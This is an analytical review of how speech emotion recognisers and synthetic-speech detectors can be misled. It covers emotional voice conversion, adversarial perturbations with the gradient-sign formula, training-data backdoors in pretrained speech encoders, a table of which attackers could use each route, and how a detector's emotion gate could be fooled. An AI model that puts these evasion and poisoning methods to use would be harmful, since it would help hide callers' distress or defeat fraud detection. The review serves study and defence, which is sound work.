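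Other recent conversion papers have similar limits. *TRACE-EVC* (2026) describes a converter that follows written instructions for a relative change in emotion. The paper measures accuracy with a wav2vec2 classifier fine-tuned on ESD, and its ESD tests use only speakers from the converter's training data. *Towards Better Disentanglement in Non-Autoregressive Zero-Shot Expressive Voice Conversion* (2025) relies on emotion2vec+ and also trains its converter partly on ESD.

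Both papers also report the cosine similarity between a recogniser's internal representation of the converted clip and its representation of a genuine recording with the target emotion. This is useful for comparing converters but less informative about which label the recogniser assigns, because a clip's representation can be close to the target's and still fall on the wrong side of the recogniser's boundary between two emotions.

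Evidence on spontaneous speech is limited. When Du and colleagues converted podcast speech and acted speech with the same system, emotion2vec's output matched the intended emotion more often on the podcasts. However, the converter had trained on podcasts that software had labelled for emotion, so the experiment partly measures how closely the output of two programs matches. The result therefore does not establish that spontaneous speech is easier to convert convincingly.

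*AffectDF* ran emotion2vec+ on its whole collection of synthetic and converted speech to check how emotional it was. The predictions often differed from the emotions the systems were meant to produce, but they were spread across several emotions and neutral did not dominate. The paper treats this as a rough estimate of expressiveness, which seems right. More than half of the synthetic clips come from audio-language models prompted to repeat a sentence with a given emotion, which such models often fail to do, and the rest include ordinary text-to-speech. A mismatch could mean that a system never produced the emotion or that emotion2vec+ failed to detect it, and without listeners' labels there is no way to tell which.

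Recognisers can also give very different results for the same converted speech, as emotion2vec and Qwen3-Omni did for the output of audio-language models. A result from one recogniser therefore may not hold for another.

### Conversion that is meant to preserve emotion

Voice conversion can change a recogniser's output even when nobody wants it to. The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a competition for software that disguises who is speaking. In 2024 its organisers asked entrants to preserve the speaker's emotion as well as the words, partly because contact centres might want to send disguised calls to outside companies for analysis. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 36 systems from 13 teams.

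The organisers' recogniser had trained only on original recordings from IEMOCAP, in which ten actors hold two-person conversations. For each round of testing they trained it on four of the five pairs of actors and tested it on the remaining pair, so it always faced new speakers. It chose between neutral, sad, angry and happy. The score is the share of clips of each emotion that it labelled correctly, averaged over the four emotions:

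| Speech | How the system works | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | No processing | 71% |
| System T10-1 | Separates speech into components and trains them to keep the emotion | about 65% |
| System T9 | Blends other people's voices and adds a description of the original emotion | 61% |
| System T8-5 | Picks at random, clip by clip, between voice conversion and re-speaking a transcript | 47% |
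| System T8-1 | Transcribes the speech and reads the text out in a new voice | 30.6% |
| System T30-2 | Re-speaks a transcript with added pitch and emotion features | 29.4% |
| Random guessing | | 25% |

The best entry, which *NPU-NTU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024) describes, scored 64.5%, although the organisers judged that it broke the challenge rules. Even this system, which was designed to preserve emotion, lowered the recogniser's score by more than six percentage points. With the weakest entries, the recogniser did barely better than chance. T8-1's result is unsurprising, since a transcript contains nothing about how the speaker sounded, but T30-2 did no better despite its extra emotion features.

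Conversion reduced the recogniser's accuracy most on sad speech. The recogniser was about equally accurate on all four emotions in the original recordings, but with four submitted systems and one of the organisers' baselines it recognised almost no sad speech. That baseline rebuilds speech from a phonetic transcript and keeps the original duration of each sound, but multiplies pitch and loudness by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. With several other systems, the recogniser identified at least 80% of the happy clips but at most 45% of the sad ones. One possible reason is that many of the systems were trained to produce speech using audiobooks, whose readers rarely sound sad, though Tomashenko and colleagues did not test this.

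In some ways, this is the most relevant evidence on hidden distress. The recogniser had trained on neither converted speech nor the test speakers, and disguising the voice was enough to remove nearly every "sad" label. However, these systems change the speaker's identity, which emotional voice conversion is supposed to preserve, and several synthesise the speech from scratch. The results show that a recogniser's labels change easily, but not that anyone can choose a new label while keeping the same voice.

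They also complicate experiments on emotional conversion. If processing alone can remove a "sad" label, a change from "sad" to "neutral" doesn't prove that the converter made the voice sound neutral. A good experiment would also run clips through the same converter with their original emotion as the target. Any label changes in those clips would come from the processing, and only the additional change in clips given a new emotion would come from that emotion.

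For an operator, an odd emotion label is poor evidence of deception, because privacy software may stop a recogniser from labelling a caller "sad" even when the caller doesn't know that the service measures emotion.

### When the words stay the same

A recogniser that also reads a transcript can still react to "I can't cope any more", however cheerful a converter makes the voice. How much this helps depends on the weight that the recogniser gives to the words. Suppose it combines a distress score from the voice, v, with one from the transcript, t:

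s = wv + (1 − w)t

Suppose the transcript scores 0.7, the voice scores 0.9 before conversion and 0.1 afterwards, and the service raises an alert above 0.5. If voice and words count equally (w = 0.5), the combined score falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and the alert disappears. If the voice counts for a fifth (w = 0.2), the score falls from 0.74 to 0.58 and the alert remains. Real systems combine the two in more complicated ways, but they face the same trade-off. A recogniser that relies mostly on the words is hard to mislead by changing the voice, but it will also miss distress in someone who says "I'm fine".

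Audio-language models seem to lean heavily towards the words. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested this with 7,939 multiple-choice questions about short clips. In one part of the test, actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with various emotions, so only the sound revealed the right answer. Many of these clips came from ESD and the other acted collections that researchers use to build and test converters. When the models received only the transcript, the right answer was always "neutral":

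| Model | Transcript only | Audio only | Audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.4% | 34.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 85.4% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 81.2% | 16.5% | 15.2% |

Random guessing would score 12.5%, so most of the models used some information from the sound. Adding the transcript lowered the accuracy of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the audio was the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered "neutral" for much of the emotional speech.

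Chen and colleagues did not test converted speech, but their results suggest that a model that calls most emotional readings of "It's eleven o'clock" neutral would often miss distress in the original recording, so using a converter to hide that distress would change the model's output little. The model might also miss distress that a converter had added to a calm recording.

The outcome is harder to predict when the words carry an emotion of their own. Another part of the test used sarcastic lines from television, where the words and the tone conflict. With both audio and transcript, the models scored between 36.0% and 42.6%, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 39.0%. To find out how much of a model's score came from habit, Chen and colleagues calculated how often it would be right if it gave the same mix of answers at random:

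Expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips for which i is correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score expected from these shares alone was 23.3%, and the actual score was 42.6%, so the model did use some information from the clips. For Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the expected score was 32.0% and the actual score was 36.0%, so understanding of the clips can explain little of its score.

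When words and tone conflicted, the models tended to output "ridicule" or "frustration". A converter that makes a despairing sentence sound cheerful creates a similar conflict, so such a model might report sarcasm, which is neither the original emotion nor the intended one. This is an inference from genuine recordings, and sarcastic actors may sound quite different from a despairing speaker whose voice has been converted. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of sound.

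Conversion sometimes garbles the words, too. A recogniser that used an automatic transcript of the garbled podcast conversions by Du and colleagues would lose much of the verbal evidence that should have protected it against voice manipulation.

### Clinical scores and commercial recognisers

Voice conversion that changes an emotion label doesn't necessarily change a depression score. The depression screening tool Kintsugi Voice was trained to predict answers to a questionnaire about symptoms over the previous two weeks, whereas an emotion recogniser is trained to label a few seconds of speech. A depressed person can still sound lively while telling a funny story.

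Voice conversion could still change a depression score if it alters the features the tool relies on. If a tool relied on flat pitch, conversion to happy speech would probably lower the score, because it usually widens the pitch range. If the tool relied on long pauses, a frame-by-frame converter might not change the score at all, because it preserves timing. Processing could even raise the score by adding roughness or dulling the sound. None of the experiments above tested a depression tool on converted speech, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

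Recording length adds to the uncertainty. Kintsugi Voice needs at least 25 seconds of free speech, while the average ESD sentence lasts 2.9 seconds. Someone who wanted to change a screening result would have to keep the emotion consistent across several sentences, and a converter that does well on single sentences might drift between them. If a conversion lowered a high score only to the tool's middle band, "further evaluation recommended", the person might still receive attention.

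Stress scores may be easier to change. If tools like Voice Risk Analysis do respond to pitch, even the simple formula that shifts a speaker's average pitch should change their scores. This prediction is based on the theory behind such tools, not on a test of any product.

Researchers could test this directly by recording volunteers who have just completed the questionnaire, converting each recording to several emotions, and running the screening tool on every version. Each person's questionnaire score stays the same, so any difference between versions must come from the conversion. Including a version converted to its original emotion would again show how much of the difference comes from processing alone.

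Commercial emotion recognisers need the same kind of test, because HGFM, the wav2vec2 classifiers and emotion2vec are all research models. The two commercial models in the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are general-purpose systems and were given only unconverted speech. A vendor may have trained its recogniser on far more speakers, and the recogniser may combine the voice with the words or with earlier parts of the call. Any of these could make it more resistant to conversion than the research models, but a buyer cannot know without testing it.

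EmoFake, Yang and colleagues and the VoicePrivacy organisers all tested emotion categories, but many services use a continuous score, which conversion could affect differently. It could lower a caller's agitation score from 6 to 4 and still leave the caller labelled "angry", or change the label while barely changing the score. Poor phone lines add further uncertainty. Tomashenko and colleagues note that their challenge did not systematically test noisy, echoing or compressed speech, which is what most contact centres receive.

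## What other ways are there to mislead a recogniser, and who could use them?

Emotional voice conversion changes both what people hear and the recogniser's output. Someone who wants to change only the output can leave the voice sounding almost the same. One method is adversarial perturbation, which adds a small, computed change to a recording. Another is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the recogniser by tampering with its training data.

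The difference matters when a person checks the label. A reviewer who listened to a perturbed recording would still hear distress and have reason to doubt the label "calm", whereas a recording converted from distressed to calm sounds calm to the reviewer too.

### How a small change can flip a label

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and adjust the recording to increase the error. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

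x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the input, y is its correct label and J is the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to change each number in the input to increase the error, and ε sets how much each number changes.

The changes can be tiny because a recording contains many numbers. A simple recogniser might multiply each of the 48,000 values in a three-second clip by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, then add the results. Moving each value by 0.01 in whichever direction pushes the total towards a wrong answer changes the total by 48,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.48. Random noise of the same size would typically change it by about 0.002, because most of its effects cancel out. Real recognisers are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in them too.

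Calculating the gradient requires a copy of the network, so this is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, or nothing at all. One black-box method starts with a heavily altered input that the recogniser already gets wrong and moves it back towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. This takes many queries, and a caller to a welfare office doesn't normally see any of the recogniser's output.

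The main experiments on recognisers have been untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. Someone feigning distress needs the recogniser to output one particular label, which is harder, so the success rates below do not apply to feigned distress.

### Altered spectrograms and altered sound

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, ran five white-box and two black-box attacks on one network design. They trained it separately on German, Italian and English acted speech, with five emotions in each language:

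| Language | Accuracy before attack | Average accuracy under the white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| German | 91% | 6.3% |
| Italian | 87% | 6.8% |
| English | 91% | 6.7% |

The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 1–2%. The step-by-step black-box method outperformed most white-box attacks on German and roughly matched several on Italian, but it was much weaker on English. These results are for the most damaging version of each attack.

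The accuracies before the attacks are probably higher than they would be for new speakers, since the team divided the recordings at random and the test speakers also appeared in the training data. The team also dropped anger from all three collections, partly to balance the number of clips per emotion, so the results do not cover the emotion that a contact centre might most want to detect.

A bigger limitation is that the attacks changed spectrograms, not sound. A spectrogram is a grid of numbers giving the speech's energy in each frequency band at each moment, here 128 bands by 261 moments. It leaves out the exact alignment of the sound waves. To send an altered spectrogram to a service, an attacker would have to turn it back into sound, and the service would then calculate a new spectrogram from that sound. Small changes might be lost in these conversions. The measured accuracies therefore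 apply to an attacker who can insert numbers into the recogniser's own processing, which a caller cannot do.

Facchinetti and colleagues listened to audio versions of the altered clips and could usually tell that they had been changed, because the volume had dropped noticeably.

Other researchers have made small changes to the sound waveform itself. In an early white-box experiment that Facchinetti and colleagues describe, such changes raised one recogniser's error rate from 16% to 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between its two classes. Changes that worked on one of the experiment's two networks also worked on the other, so an attacker may be able to use a similar model to prepare an attack without having the real one.

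Gao, Yan and Dong (2022), in *Black-box adversarial attacks through speech distortion for speech emotion recognition*, describe an attack that requires neither a copy of the recogniser nor access to its outputs. They used three distortions from research on disguising speakers, all of which produce playable audio. The first stretches or squeezes the frequency scale, as if the speaker's vocal tract had changed length. The second moves the resonances of the vocal tract, and the third smooths out rapid changes in the spectrum over time.

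Gao and colleagues tested their attack on three recognisers, using four emotions from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. In the best case for the attacker, accuracy fell from 78.08% to 8.70%. The word error rate of a transcription program rose from 11.23% to 17.47%, which the paper's abstract wrongly calls a decrease. The team presents this as the first black-box attack on emotion recognisers, but *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018) had described one four years earlier.

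The figure of 8.70% is strange because a recogniser that ignored its input would average 25% over four emotions. To score far below that, it has to keep responding to emotion but attach the wrong labels, for instance by labelling most sad clips as excited. It isn't clear how a distortion that takes no account of the emotion or the recogniser could cause this. Even the mildest distortions cut accuracy to between 19% and 28%. By contrast, VoicePrivacy Challenge systems that discarded the original voice and re-spoke a transcript still left a recogniser slightly above chance on the same collection. Distortion plausibly damages recognition, but I would not rely on the size of this effect until another team has reproduced it.

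### Newer encoders

Both of these studies attacked networks that learned emotion from spectrograms and similar features. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, instead tested recognisers built on the large pretrained encoders wav2vec2, HuBERT and WavLM. They left each encoder unchanged, trained a simple classifier on top to recognise four emotions in IEMOCAP, and then attacked the waveform with full knowledge of the whole system.

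| Encoder | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| HuBERT | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| WavLM | 71.2% | 1.3% |

The added noise could have at most a thousandth of the energy of the speech. Scores below chance make sense because the attacks steer each clip away from its correct label. The test was also strict, because the team ran four different attacks on every clip and counted the clip as correct only if the recogniser got it right every time.

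Mousavi and colleagues explain the weakness with a simple condition. An encoder turns a clip into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one for each emotion. The label is safe if

‖r‖ < m

where r is how far the attack moves the point and m is the distance from the original point to the nearest boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a point can move a long way without crossing a boundary. The attacks evidently push almost every emotion clip across one. Retraining the encoders to limit this movement, and the classifier to widen the margins, raised accuracy under attack only to between 30% and 34%.

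So better encoders have not removed the problem for an attacker who has the model. However, the team tested only digital files and did not play the altered sound through a loudspeaker or send it down a phone line. They also caution that limiting the total noise doesn't guarantee that people can't hear it.

An attacker can get full access to these encoders, because anyone can download them. Mousavi and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on speech transcription carried over from one such encoder to another. If a service builds its recogniser on a public encoder, an attacker could prepare a perturbation on a copy of the encoder without knowing the service's classifier. It is unknown how well this would work against a commercial emotion recogniser.

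### Backdoors in the training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the recogniser is in service. They add a trigger, such as a short, faint sound, to some of the training clips and change those clips' labels to a chosen emotion. The recogniser learns to associate the trigger with that emotion. It then behaves normally until it receives a recording that contains the trigger.

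Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, used a snippet of synthetic speech as the trigger and "angry" as the chosen label. They fine-tuned four encoders on four collections of emotional speech and varied the share of poisoned training clips from 10% to 100%. Their main results are for 60%. They show how often the poisoned recogniser answered "angry" when a test clip contained the trigger:

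| Collection | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec2 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic, natural speech, 3 emotions) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| JL Corpus (English, acted, 10 emotions) | 88.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 66.0% |
| CaFE (French, acted, 7 emotions) | 74.1% | 87.9% | 75.9% | 62.1% |
| CASIA (Mandarin, acted, 6 emotions) | 45.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 37.5% |

The average is 74%. On clips without the trigger, poisoning lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 84.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the backdoor. But the 84.6% is an average over all poisoning levels up to 60%, and the loss at 60% may be larger.

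The paper's abstract refers to "low poisoning ratios", which is hard to reconcile with 60%. In a balanced collection with seven emotions, relabelling 60% of the clips as angry would leave about two-thirds of them with that label, which anyone who counted the labels would notice. Smaller shares had some effect. On the English collection, the attack passed 80% success against the wav2vec2 recogniser with roughly 40% of the clips poisoned, but it needed far more against WavLM. These results don't show that a handful of bad clips can corrupt an emotion recogniser.

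The success rate also includes clips that were already angry, which an uncompromised recogniser would label "angry" too. In a collection with only three emotions, such as the Arabic one, these clips could make up a large part of the total.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the table. In an example using wav2vec2 and the French collection, the poisoned recogniser labelled only about 2% of triggered clips correctly, averaged over the seven emotions. If the trigger produced "angry" in three-quarters of cases, the genuinely angry clips alone should have lifted that average above 10%. In this example, the trigger seems to have scattered the labels instead of changing them all to "angry". Huang and colleagues also describe the trigger as imperceptible, but none of their three measures is a listening test.

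In *EmoAttack*, Yao, Xing and colleagues (2024) attacked systems that recognise spoken commands or identify speakers, rather than emotion recognisers. They used emotional voice conversion as the trigger. They converted the emotion of some training clips, mostly from neutral to something stronger, and gave those clips a false label. A poisoned system might then classify "stop" as "go" when the voice has been converted to sound angry, or mistake one speaker for another.

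With only 50 or 60 poisoned clips, EmoAttack worked more than 99.9% of the time and changed accuracy on ordinary speech by less than one percentage point. This suggests that converted speech has consistent features that a network can learn quickly, though these could be the emotion itself, traces of the conversion software, or both. The result isn't evidence that emotion recognisers are equally easy to poison, because EmoAttack used a recogniser only to help choose the clips and check the conversions.

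### Who could use each route

Access differs more between attackers than the success rates suggest. None of the experiments on emotion recognisers above sent altered speech through a phone line, so the last column of this table is inferred from how each method works:

| Attacker and method | Access needed | Possible motive | Effect of a phone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, voice conversion | Software between microphone and phone, or a recording to edit before sending | Hide or feign distress | Probably survives, since the line carries pitch, loudness and timing |
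| Speaker, general distortion | The same | Hide distress | May survive, since it changes the whole spectrum |
| Speaker, computed perturbation | The same, plus a copy of the recogniser or a similar one | Hide distress, or feign it with a targeted attack | Probably weakened, since the line discards fine detail |
| Someone who handles the recording, any of these methods | The stored file, plus a model for computed perturbations | Misrepresent the speaker | None if the edit comes after the call |
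| Data supplier, backdoor | Much of the training data, and a way to add the trigger later | Control the label of chosen recordings | Unknown |

A live speaker has the fewest options. Mousavi and colleagues computed each perturbation to fit one particular recording, and nobody can do that for a sentence the speaker hasn't finished. A recogniser that takes in 16,000 values per second can also use frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, but traditional phone lines cut off those above about 3,400 Hz, which would remove any part of the perturbation above that limit.

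A fixed noise that works on any speech would avoid the timing problem. Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020) added such a noise to internet calls in real time in *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*. They reported success, but the software they tested it against detects the topic of a conversation, not emotion.

A speaker can also mislead a recogniser by acting. Most recognisers for acted speech were trained on people pretending, so a caller who puts on a cheerful voice produces the kind of speech they were trained to recognise. Acting needs no software, works over any phone line and leaves no trace of editing. For a single short call, voice conversion is useful mainly to people who can't keep up the act.

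Misleading a recogniser is much easier for someone who handles the recording, because they can alter the file after the call, without the time pressure of live conversion. A contact-centre employee might want angry customers to sound satisfied, and a party to a dispute might want an opponent to sound hostile. An employee of the recogniser's vendor might also have access to the model, which would make the white-box results relevant. If a person may later listen to the file, conversion suits an attacker with access to the recording better, because it also changes what the listener hears.

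A data supplier needs access to the training data and later, perhaps through an accomplice, to the recordings that should set off the backdoor. Yao and colleagues point out that developers sometimes outsource data collection or training to save money, which would give a supplier access to the training data. An attacker could also poison a copy of a popular public collection, which could affect many recognisers because so many researchers rely on the same few collections. But the results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker would have to control a large part of the data. Their trigger is made of speech, so it may get through a phone line better than faint noise would.

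The studies above document no real incidents, since all the emotion recognisers they attacked were research models. Facchinetti and colleagues give five hypothetical examples of the danger, including a depressed patient whom a tool classifies as healthy and a nervous job applicant who comes across as hostile. The applicant would have no reason to cause that error, so the attacker would have to be someone else with access to the recording or the model.

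A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that no attacks have occurred. A successful attack looks like an ordinary wrong label, and recognisers mislabel spontaneous speech so often that an operator would have little reason to suspect tampering.

### Hiding emotion as a privacy measure

Some researchers treat the recogniser as the attacker. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) uses the term "emotion inference attacks" for software that works out people's emotions from their voices, and explores audio editing features as a defence that users could apply themselves. Gao and colleagues also give privacy as a reason for their work, since a person with emotional problems may not want software to analyse their voice.

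The concern is reasonable, because a person who asks a smart speaker for the weather has agreed to let it process their words, but not necessarily to let a company record that they sounded unhappy.

*Emotionless* (2019) proposes a layer of software between users and the cloud services that process their speech. The layer transforms the features that reveal emotion, then uses voice conversion to produce a cleaned-up signal that aims to keep the speech useful to the service. In tests, an emotion recogniser identified the speaker's emotional state less often after this processing. A dishonest caller could use the same technique to hide distress.

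Testa, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used perturbation in DARE-GP, a system that adds noise to speech to hide emotion from smart speakers while keeping the words clear enough to transcribe. It finds the noise with genetic programming, which tries many candidates, keeps the best and recombines them. According to Syracuse University's *Smart Speakers, Smarter Protection*, a separate device emits the noise, so the method has to work on sound travelling through a room. That is closer to real use than an attack on a digital file, but a smart speaker in a home is still a different setting from a telephone call.

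The noise can make a smart speaker detect sadness, anger or frustration in someone who feels none of them. These unpredictable errors help protect users because they stop the software from learning their moods, but Syracuse University reports that the team would prefer the output to be neutral. A false "angry" may do no harm when someone is using a voice assistant, but on a call to a benefits office or an insurer, it could lead staff to treat the caller with suspicion. A false "neutral" on such a call could keep the caller from getting help they needed.

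## How do detectors tell altered speech from untouched speech?

A service can run a detector alongside its emotion recogniser to check whether someone has altered a call. The detector doesn't have the original recording for comparison, so it has to look for signs of alteration in the one it receives.

### Traces of conversion

Many converters first produce a spectrogram, which a separate program called a vocoder turns into sound. The vocoder has to estimate how the sound waves line up, which can leave faint patterns, sometimes at high frequencies, that a human throat and mouth would not produce.

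Fine timing can also reveal converted speech. In *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) plotted the pitch of one angry sentence by a real speaker next to two versions that converters had made from neutral speech. Both converters raised the pitch, as anger does, but it jumped abruptly where the real speaker's pitch changed smoothly. The plot covers only one sentence, so it can't show how common such jumps are.

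Some features of speech normally change together, such as loudness, pitch and harshness in a shout. A converter that changes only one of them can produce a combination that is rare in real voices, which is another sign of alteration.

### From waveform to score

Early detectors relied on features that engineers chose by hand. According to the survey *Audio Deepfake Detection*, these features often miss subtle differences and work poorly against new kinds of attack, so most developers now let a neural network learn the features instead.

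RawNet2 works directly on the waveform. Its first layer, SincNet, is a bank of filters that each pass one band of frequencies:

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

Here n is a position in the filter, sinc(z) is sin(z)/z, and f₁ and f₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band, as fractions of the sampling rate. These two limits define the whole filter, whereas an ordinary convolutional filter needs a separate weight for every position. Blocks of convolutional layers then detect patterns in the filtered sound. A recurrent layer processes those patterns in order and summarises them, and the final layers turn the summary into a score.

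AASIST starts in a similar way but then builds two graphs, one whose nodes stand for frequency regions and one whose nodes stand for stretches of time. Each node collects information from the others. In simplified form:

h′ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼWhⱼ

hⱼ is the description of node j, W is a learned matrix, and the attention weights αᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, set how much node i takes from node j. A later stage links the two graphs, so the network can connect an odd sound in one frequency band with the moment when it occurs. A plain average over the recording might dilute such a brief fault.

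Recent detectors typically put a neural classifier on top of a self-supervised encoder, as Das, El Kheir and colleagues explain in *Can SSL Frontend Generalize to All-Type Audio Spoofing?*. A common choice is XLS-R, a version of wav2vec2 trained on speech in many languages. Developers can train only the classifier or retrain the encoder as well. Encoders learn mostly from the regularities of speech and may lose some details that reveal a vocoder. In an experiment in *Two Views, One Truth* (2025), the best method of combining spectral features with such an encoder cut the equal error rate (EER) by 38% relative to the encoder alone.

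### Why a new generator can get through

A detector learns to separate the genuine and synthetic recordings in its training data, and it can use any difference between them. If every generator in that data leaves the same faint buzz, the detector can learn to detect only the buzz. It will then classify speech from a new generator that leaves no buzz as genuine.

Detectors may rely on differences that don't come from the generator. Chinchmalatpure, Chinchmalatpure and Chavan (2026), in *Defense Against Synthetic Speech*, point out that when genuine recordings contain background noise and converted ones are clean, a detector can learn to recognise the noise. They use a dataset whose makers separated each voice from its background, converted the voice and then mixed the background back in. This prevents the detector from relying on missing noise, but the separation software may leave traces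 of its own, which a detector could learn instead unless the genuine recordings go through the same step.

Detectors can also use silence as a shortcut. *Phonetic-DeepKANet* mentions an earlier detector, designed to compare sound, text and emotion, that became less accurate when the silent parts of recordings were removed, and concludes that it had overfitted to silence. That is plausible, although pause length can also be a legitimate clue.

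Zhu, Koppisetti and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, show how much accuracy a detector can lose outside its training collection. The team works for Reality Defender, a company that sells detection software, and SLIM is its own design. Every detector in this table had trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of synthetic and converted speech, and the figures are EERs:

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | Clips of public figures | Newer generators |
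|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.0% | 22.3% | 37.8% | 33.9% |
| Multilingual wav2vec2, encoder unchanged | 3.3% | 19.6% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| Multilingual wav2vec2, encoder retrained | 0.3% | 4.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrained encoder with AASIST | 0.2% | 3.6% | 17.5% | 14.5% |
| SLIM, encoders unchanged | 0.6% | 8.3% | 12.9% | 13.5% |

ASVspoof 2021 includes more than 100 kinds of generated speech, most of them new to the detectors. But it is easier than the last two tests because some of its genuine recordings come from the same source as the training data.

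In *ProSDD*, Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) report an even larger failure. They trained RawNet2, AASIST and an XLS-R detector on ASVspoof 2024, where the fake training clips are all text-to-speech, and tested them on EmoFake, where the fakes are all converted recordings. The EERs were 49%, 63% and 59%. An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to score converted speech as more genuine than genuine speech. Converted speech begins as a real recording and often keeps its timing, so a detector that has learned the timing faults of text-to-speech may miss it. When trained on ASVspoof 2019, which includes converted speech, the same designs had EERs of 9–22% on EmoFake.

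The type of attack probably doesn't explain the whole failure. These detectors also had EERs between 26% and 44% on ASVspoof 2024's own test set, so they had learned little that applied to new generators. The two training collections differ in their genuine speech as well.

*AffectDF* reports that adding emotional fakes to the training data helped some designs more than others and often made detectors worse on conventional tests. Several teams have therefore tried to build knowledge of emotion into the detector itself.

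### A detector for each emotion

Such detectors are designed in the hope that software still handles emotion badly. *The Affective Bridge* (2025) argues that people notice inconsistent emotion in fake audio more easily than other faults. *EMOANTI* (2025) describes a detector that takes emotion-related features from a fine-tuned wav2vec2 encoder and refines them before classification. For video with sound, *EMO-BOOST* (Marik, Klemt and Rohrbach, 2026) argues that high-level cues of this kind can help detectors that look for low-level traces cope with new generators.

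In an earlier paper from the group behind ProSDD, Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues (2025), in *Can Emotion Fool Anti-spoofing?*, took a different approach. They fine-tuned RawNet2 on emotional text-to-speech to get a general detector, then made four copies and trained each one further on a single emotion. An emotion recogniser, called the gate, decides how much each copy counts:

y = Σᵢ SᵢEᵢ

Sᵢ is the score from the detector for emotion i, and Eᵢ is the gate's probability for that emotion. The team slightly evened out these probabilities because emotions overlap, and because a high probability for the wrong emotion could otherwise let one unsuitable detector determine the result.

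They trained on speech from one text-to-speech system and tested on another, with different speakers. All the genuine speech was acted and came from ESD. The ensemble reduced the EER from 9.65% to 5.33%, but the detector specialised in happy speech did slightly better alone:

| Detector | Neutral | Happy | Angry | Sad | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, before specialisation | 5.83% | 8.00% | 9.25% | 13.67% | 9.65% |
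| Specialised in happy speech | 2.08% | 6.67% | 4.00% | 5.75% | 5.02% |
| Specialised in neutral speech | 3.50% | 7.92% | 7.67% | 7.08% | 6.79% |
| Specialised in sad speech | 3.58% | 9.00% | 5.08% | 7.67% | 6.92% |
| Specialised in angry speech | 9.58% | 13.25% | 7.08% | 12.83% | 11.02% |
| Ensemble | 2.92% | 6.75% | 5.58% | 5.75% | 5.33% |

These results cast some doubt on the value of specialising detectors by emotion. The happy-speech detector beat the angry-speech detector on angry speech and the sad-speech detector on sad speech. Each specialised copy also had up to 100 more passes through its training data, in smaller batches. The comparison doesn't include a general detector with the same extra training, so the improvement may come more from that training than from specialisation. The ensemble does have a practical advantage, because nobody has to know in advance which copy will perform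 best.

The gate is itself an emotion recogniser, so an attacker might try to make it misclassify the emotion. Suppose the system flags a recording as synthetic when its combined score exceeds 0.5. A fake cheerful recording scores 0.8 on the happy-speech detector, 0.7 on the neutral one, 0.6 on the sad one and 0.3 on the angry one. If the gate gives "happy" a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the combined score is 0.72 and the system flags the recording. If a small perturbation makes the gate give the 0.7 weight to "angry" instead, the score falls to 0.42 and the fake goes undetected.

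There is a limit to this attack. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so

min Sᵢ ≤ y ≤ max Sᵢ

and a misled gate can't hide a recording that all four detectors would flag. Sending every recording to the angry-speech detector would have raised the EER to 11.02%, only a little worse than the general detector. An attacker who could find the weakest detector for each recording might do more damage, and a perturbation could also change the four scores directly.

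Emotional voice conversion also changes the gate's output, but this is not necessarily a problem, because if a sad recording now sounds happy, the detector trained on fake happy speech is arguably the right one to use. The experiment didn't include converted recordings or attacks on the gate, so all of this is inferred from the formula.

### Style that doesn't fit the words

SLIM looks for a mismatch between what a person says and how they say it. Zhu and colleagues reason that the two are connected in real speech, whereas generators usually treat words and style (speaker identity, emotion, accent) as independent and then combine them.

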